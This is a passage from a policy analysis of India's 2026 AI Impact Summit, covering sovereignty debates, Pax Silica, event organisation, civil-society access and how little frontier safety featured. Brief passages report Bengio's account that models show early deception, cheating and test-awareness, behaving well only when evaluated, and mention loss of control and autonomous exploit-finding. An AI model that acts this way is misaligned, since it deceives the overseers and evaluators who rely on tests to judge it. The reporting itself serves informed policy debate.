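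Kratsios defined real sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". Under this definition, a country buys the American "stack" (the chips, data centres and models that AI needs), keeps its sensitive data at home and adapts the models to its own languages. "They build it; it's yours," he said. To help countries pay, he announced new financing from several American agencies and a fund at the World Bank. A National Champions Initiative would include foreign AI companies in the export packages, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers.

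Kratsios called self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country, and a joint study by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies largely supports him, finding full control of the AI stack infeasible for most countries. The study recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and insists on systems that work together. Vaishnaw described India's strategy in similar terms, as "self-reliant yet globally integrated".

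The main disagreement is about what happens if the supplier changes its mind. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", according to Nolan. A country can own a data centre and still need replacement chips and newer models from abroad. In his speech, Kratsios reminded his hosts that the previous administration had restricted AI exports and put India in a "supposed second tier", and that Trump had repealed the rule. He meant this as a reason to trust Washington, but the restriction and its repeal also show that an American election can change the terms on which India buys chips.

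### India joins Pax Silica

On 20 February, the day Kratsios spoke, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of critical minerals, semiconductors and AI technology. The United States had launched it in December 2025, according to The Quint's *India joins US-led Pax Silica alliance* (2026). The group already included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel. Nolan describes its purpose as countering Chinese AI efforts. India joined after a quarrel with Washington over Indian purchases of discounted Russian oil, as the Associated Press's *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains* (2026) noted.

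Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who signed the agreement, said the members were saying no to "weaponised dependency". The agreement looks like a bet by India that relying on the United States for parts of the supply chain is safer than relying on China. That fits the American meaning of sovereignty but is harder to reconcile with Macron's praise for India's independence a day earlier.

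Most practical results were still to come in June, when India signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Helberg told IANS, in *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026), that India had "the potential to be a comprehensive partner" and that the initiative made more work on chips and minerals possible. India has joined Pax Silica but still backs the UN process. Other countries are also hedging. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both Pax Silica and China's new organisation.

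### How the event ran

*Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) describes a poorly organised event. Police closed roads for official motorcades, and speakers and delegates missed meetings because they were stuck in traffic. Exhibitors said that on the first day staff cleared the hall around midday for a visit by Modi and kept the gates shut until about six. One start-up founder returned to find his devices stolen, though police later recovered them. Delegates queued for hours and struggled to get a phone signal. Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had cancelled a few days earlier. Staff from India's Galgotias University presented a commercial robot dog from the Chinese firm Unitree as their own work, and the government told the university to leave. Perrigo adds that the authorities had reportedly evicted homeless people from the road to the venue.

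### Who had a voice

Company chiefs had a roundtable with government leaders, but civil-society groups had no equivalent. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, complained that the organisers left these groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives came. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The dates also kept people away, because the week included Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan.

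S. Krishnan of the IT ministry described mass attendance as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI, according to Brookings. This claim has some merit. Nelson welcomed the end of the invitation-only format, and thousands of young Indian engineers attended who could not have gone to the Bletchley summit. But on 19 February, when access would have mattered most because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were speaking, the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security. The three addressed a hall that Perrigo describes as more than half empty.

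The text of the declaration was almost finished by 10 February, so attending the summit would not have given anyone a say in it. Civil-society groups needed to be heard before then. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), a coalition of digital rights groups found that the summit did not meaningfully take up recommendations from grassroots organisations, including calls for transparency obligations and independent oversight.

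Human-rights groups objected as much to how governments use AI as to what companies build. Amnesty International said the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices", and pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare. In 2024 it had warned that automated welfare systems in India and elsewhere could cut people off from essential benefits because of flawed data, biased algorithms and too little human checking. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had said before the opening that the summit "promises little more than spectacle".

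Modi's MANAV vision calls for transparent rules and "robust oversight", which is close to what these groups want. At his press conference, Vaishnaw cited new Indian rules that require labels on AI-generated content, and the principle that whatever is illegal offline is illegal online. Those rules may help against deepfakes, but they don't protect people whom a government's own system has wrongly removed from a welfare list.

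## How far the risks of the most advanced AI featured

Governments already use the automated welfare systems that Amnesty International criticised, whereas frontier AI safety deals mostly with harms that are still to come or have only just begun. In New Delhi, governments left these future and emerging harms out of their declaration, but the heads of three leading AI companies raised them on the main stage, and specialists discussed them at length in side meetings.

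### What governments and companies left out

The text of the New Delhi Declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Renaming explains some of this. "Secure" had replaced "Safe" in the title of the safety theme. Negotiators also renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the Trusted AI Commons, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the advisory firm DGA Group. A research network may also have been renamed. Before the summit, Transformer reported that Rachel Adams and several partners would launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety. In June, Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the safety working group, called what seems to be the same body the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI.

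The change of wording doesn't necessarily change the work. "Security" can cover cyberattacks and the misuse of models for weapons. It fits loss of control less well, because that danger comes from the model itself. The signers don't name any of these dangers.

The companies' New Delhi pledges are also a long way from the ones they made in Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
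| Risk assessment | Companies assess severe risks throughout a model's life | Companies test some systems in more languages and cultural settings |
| Thresholds | Companies define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable | None |
| Refusal to build or release | Companies hold back a model if they cannot keep its risks below the threshold | None |
| Publication | Safety frameworks | Statistics on how people use AI |

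Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the earlier pledges and the new ones. The new pledges do not cancel the old ones, but Perrigo noted that they contain no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. DGA Group interprets the language pledge as a way to extend safety testing beyond English. It could have that effect if a company checked whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English also refuses in Tamil, but the pledge does not require this check.

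Seoul's record weakens the contrast somewhat. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that several signers had still not published the frameworks they promised, and that their openness and use of outside evaluators had been uneven. Still, outsiders could tell which companies had fallen short because the companies had made specific promises about severe risks, a check that won't be possible with the New Delhi pledges.

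### What the company chiefs said

On 19 February, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He said such a system could eventually run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than the best scientists. He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. He admitted that OpenAI could be wrong.

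Altman argued that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", so control should be spread widely. He also warned that capable open-source biology models could help people create new pathogens, and that society as a whole would have to prepare a defence. He openly accepted that some things will go wrong when control is shared, in order to avoid one thing going "mega wrong". This approach makes sense only if the smaller failures stay small, but a pathogen released by one person might cause widespread harm.

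Altman also said the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate countries' work on AI and respond quickly when circumstances changed. OpenAI first proposed this in 2023, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Altman did not say whether the new body would have inspectors or could stop a company from training a model, and its importance would depend on those powers. The Standard reported the proposal under the headline *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. The next day, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI on behalf of the United States, where OpenAI is based.

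Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, "maybe within the next five years". He predicted that it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). To Perrigo, Hassabis seemed to have halved his earlier forecast of five to ten years. That may read too much into one sentence, since Hassabis had said "five to eight years" the day before, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026).

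Business Today (2026) reported that Hassabis was more specific in a session before his keynote, where he named two dangers: people or governments using AI to do harm, and systems not doing what their makers expect as they get closer to AGI. He told the BBC in Delhi that research on the threats needed "to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted "smart regulation", according to Bernama's *Google's AI Boss Calls for More Research on Threats Posed by AI* (2026).

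Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke for just over five minutes. He expected AI to surpass most people at most mental tasks within "a small number of years", and in one sentence he listed his worries about models that act on their own, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). This was probably the most practical safety proposal in the three speeches, because India could accept it without waiting for a treaty. Neither the declaration nor the companies' pledges provides for such tests.

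In these speeches, none of the three offered to slow down or accept a new limit on their own models. Perrigo describes them as "in dealmaking mode", and Amodei suggested that advanced AI might bring India 25 percent annual growth, a number he conceded might "sound absurd". The forecasts may be sincere, but the speakers' companies sell AI and benefit when customers believe them.

Modi took a different approach to safety, asking for transparent "glass box" safety rules, a trusted global framework for data, and human values built into AI, according to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Rules that everyone can inspect would help with many kinds of harm, but a government could not use them to decide what to do about a model that its makers cannot control.

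### Safety in the side rooms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the main scientific document on these risks, came out about two weeks before the summit. It brought together the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could cause harm, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The countries at Bletchley had commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, including India and China, each nominated an adviser, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to the full report's list of contributors.

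The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in 2025 but declined to back the second. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The reasons for the US decision are unclear, and the report did not need American approval. But most leading AI developers are American, so this shared account of the risks lacked the backing of the government with the most direct power over them.

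In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes detecting when someone is testing them. A model that can detect a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards, which matters for governments that rely on tests.

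Bengio was due to speak about the report at the Canadian embassy in New Delhi, but he got stuck at a roadblock for 45 minutes and gave the talk over a blurry video link, according to Nolan. He was also on his way to dinner with Modi, so the incident is weak evidence of where safety stood at the summit.

The fullest discussions of frontier safety took place at three events run by AI Safety Connect, a group co-founded by Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes. The first was a day-long meeting on 18 February. The second, held with DGA Group at the Imperial Hotel the next evening, came hours after India's IT minister announced the company pledges. Hodes welcomed the pledges but said "We need more," according to New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*. He said they did not address how companies assess risks before releasing a model, or how anyone holds companies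 to account when things go wrong.

That evening's panels included people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The organisers asked companies to bring a commitment, a pilot project or a measurement to the next conversation. This modest request suggests that the evening had settled little.

Accounts of the week barely mention the government AI safety institutes that several countries set up after the Bletchley summit to test frontier models. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a representative on a panel about differences between national standards. India's institute was still being set up. DGA Group found no concrete progress on the standards and evaluations that earlier summits had discussed, apart from the Trusted AI Commons. The institutes may have met privately, but they did little to publicise any joint tests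 or agreement on methods in New Delhi.

AI Safety Connect held its third event as part of the official programme. On 20 February, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia discussed international coordination on frontier safety with Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, and Stuart Russell at Bharat Mandapam. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records "notable tension" over the race between companies and the difficulty of slowing it down. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* presents the session as the end of a "track" on safety coordination, and stresses that developing countries should help write the rules. The room had 200 seats, according to AI Safety Connect's *International AI Safety Coordination*, and the whole summit drew about 600,000 people by the government's count.

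DGA Group concludes that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but were "largely absent from the high-level public discussions". It co-hosted one of those side events, which gave it good access but also some interest in making them seem important. Its conclusion is more accurate for the political leaders than for the company chiefs, who briefly mentioned pathogens and autonomous models on the main stage.

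Other attendees came away with different impressions, perhaps because hundreds of sessions ran side by side. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, wrote that the summit "almost seemed like a shift back" to the discussions at the first British summit. But Casovan was referring to the emphasis on global cooperation and shared tools, which is not specific to AI risk. *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, by the American non-profit Fathom, describes a summit that gave up ambition on governance in exchange for wide access and optimism.

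### The organisers' defence

Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission told Transformer before the summit that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He accepted that risks existed, giving the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but he said that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

That is accurate but gives little information about models that did not exist during those two years. According to Transformer, both Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that their newest models might pose serious dangers. The UN's scientific panel on AI, of which Ravindran is a member, described the underlying problem in its first report in July. As Brookings summarises the argument, governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

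Ravindran gave a more substantial defence in his interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, saying that safety was present at the summit in another form. "I would say", he told her, that more than 60 percent of the events had dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's written summary of the interview makes a much larger claim, that more than 60 percent of events focused on safety, trust and collaboration. It leaves out both his hedge and the word "access".

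Checking even the smaller claim would require a full list of sessions by subject, which the organisers do not appear to have published. The total number of sessions is also uncertain. Business Today expected more than 700, DGA Group counted over 500 and Fathom gives 400.

Twelve official announcements listed alongside Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026), all from 20 February, allow a very rough check of Ravindran's 60 percent estimate. One is about frontier safety and another about ethics and human oversight. Including those on access, inclusion and cooperation brings the count to seven or eight, close to his figure. Announcements picked by a press office cannot represent hundreds of sessions, but they suggest that his estimate may be about right for the broad category and far too high for safety alone.

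Whether the broad category counts as safety is a separate question. Ravindran argued that AI could improve basic health care, schooling and public services for huge numbers of people, so it would be wrong to start the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". He gave no basis for that number and probably meant it as a caricature. His better point was that nobody yet understands well what safe AI looks like in the Global South, and that developers there lack the data and tests to find out. A health ministry already has a safety problem if it cannot tell whether a chatbot gives sound advice in its own language.

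This view also has support outside the Indian government. The press release for the International AI Safety Report, carried by the news agency AAP, ties safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. India has also shown that it will regulate harms it considers urgent. Six days before the summit, it announced rules that require platforms to remove deepfakes within three hours, according to DGA Group. These rules are binding, unlike anything the summit produced.

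Ravindran also counts job losses as a safety issue, and by that standard the summit did less well on safety than he suggests. Perrigo found little mention of the danger AI coding tools might pose to India's technology workers, even as the company chiefs promoted those tools.

The opposing argument is that few people are in a position to prevent a disaster. A few companies in two countries decide how to train frontier models, what to test for and when to release them. If a new model shows signs of acting against its developers' wishes, those developers and the governments with power over them need to talk urgently. Lucia Velasco told Transformer that it "wouldn't make sense" to discuss such a case with every country. A large summit is also a poor place to share details that an attacker could use.

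Both arguments are sound but incomplete, and a summit with hundreds of sessions had room for both subjects. Ravindran makes a good case against leading with severe risks, but that does not explain why the declaration leaves them out entirely. The signers included vocational training and energy efficiency, and could have added a line about weapons or loss of control without taking anything away from either. Velasco's small forum would need the United States and China to want it, and in February neither showed much sign of that.

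### What changed after February

Within four months, one of the risks governments had left out of the declaration had become a practical problem for India. Nidhi Singh told Ravindran in June that new models could find weaknesses in software on their own and combine several steps to exploit them. She said people would have considered this speculative a year earlier.

Ravindran compared it to a "black swan", an event that nobody sees coming. But cybersecurity was one of the two main concerns of the countries at Bletchley in 2023, so the danger was already known, though the exact capability may have been a surprise. He did not expect a catastrophe, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. He acknowledged that this depends on defenders moving faster than attackers, and predicted that such checks would soon become a normal part of software testing.

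It also depends on having the models. Developers had restricted access to the most capable ones, and Ravindran said it was unclear whether Indian models could do the same work, "because we did not focus on this at the beginning". He thought India should try to join the two countries that lead in AI, or use the size of its market to bargain for access. Access and frontier safety, which much of the argument about the summit had treated as separate issues, were now harder to separate, because a country without a frontier model needed access to one to protect its own software.

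Some governments have since returned to the subject in a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It is unclear whether India was one of the six.

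The Paris Call covers what Hodes had found missing in New Delhi, and six countries support it, compared with 90 for the declaration. It has fewer signers and more about safety, which roughly fits Velasco's argument. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, so the group lacks the two governments that such a forum would need most.
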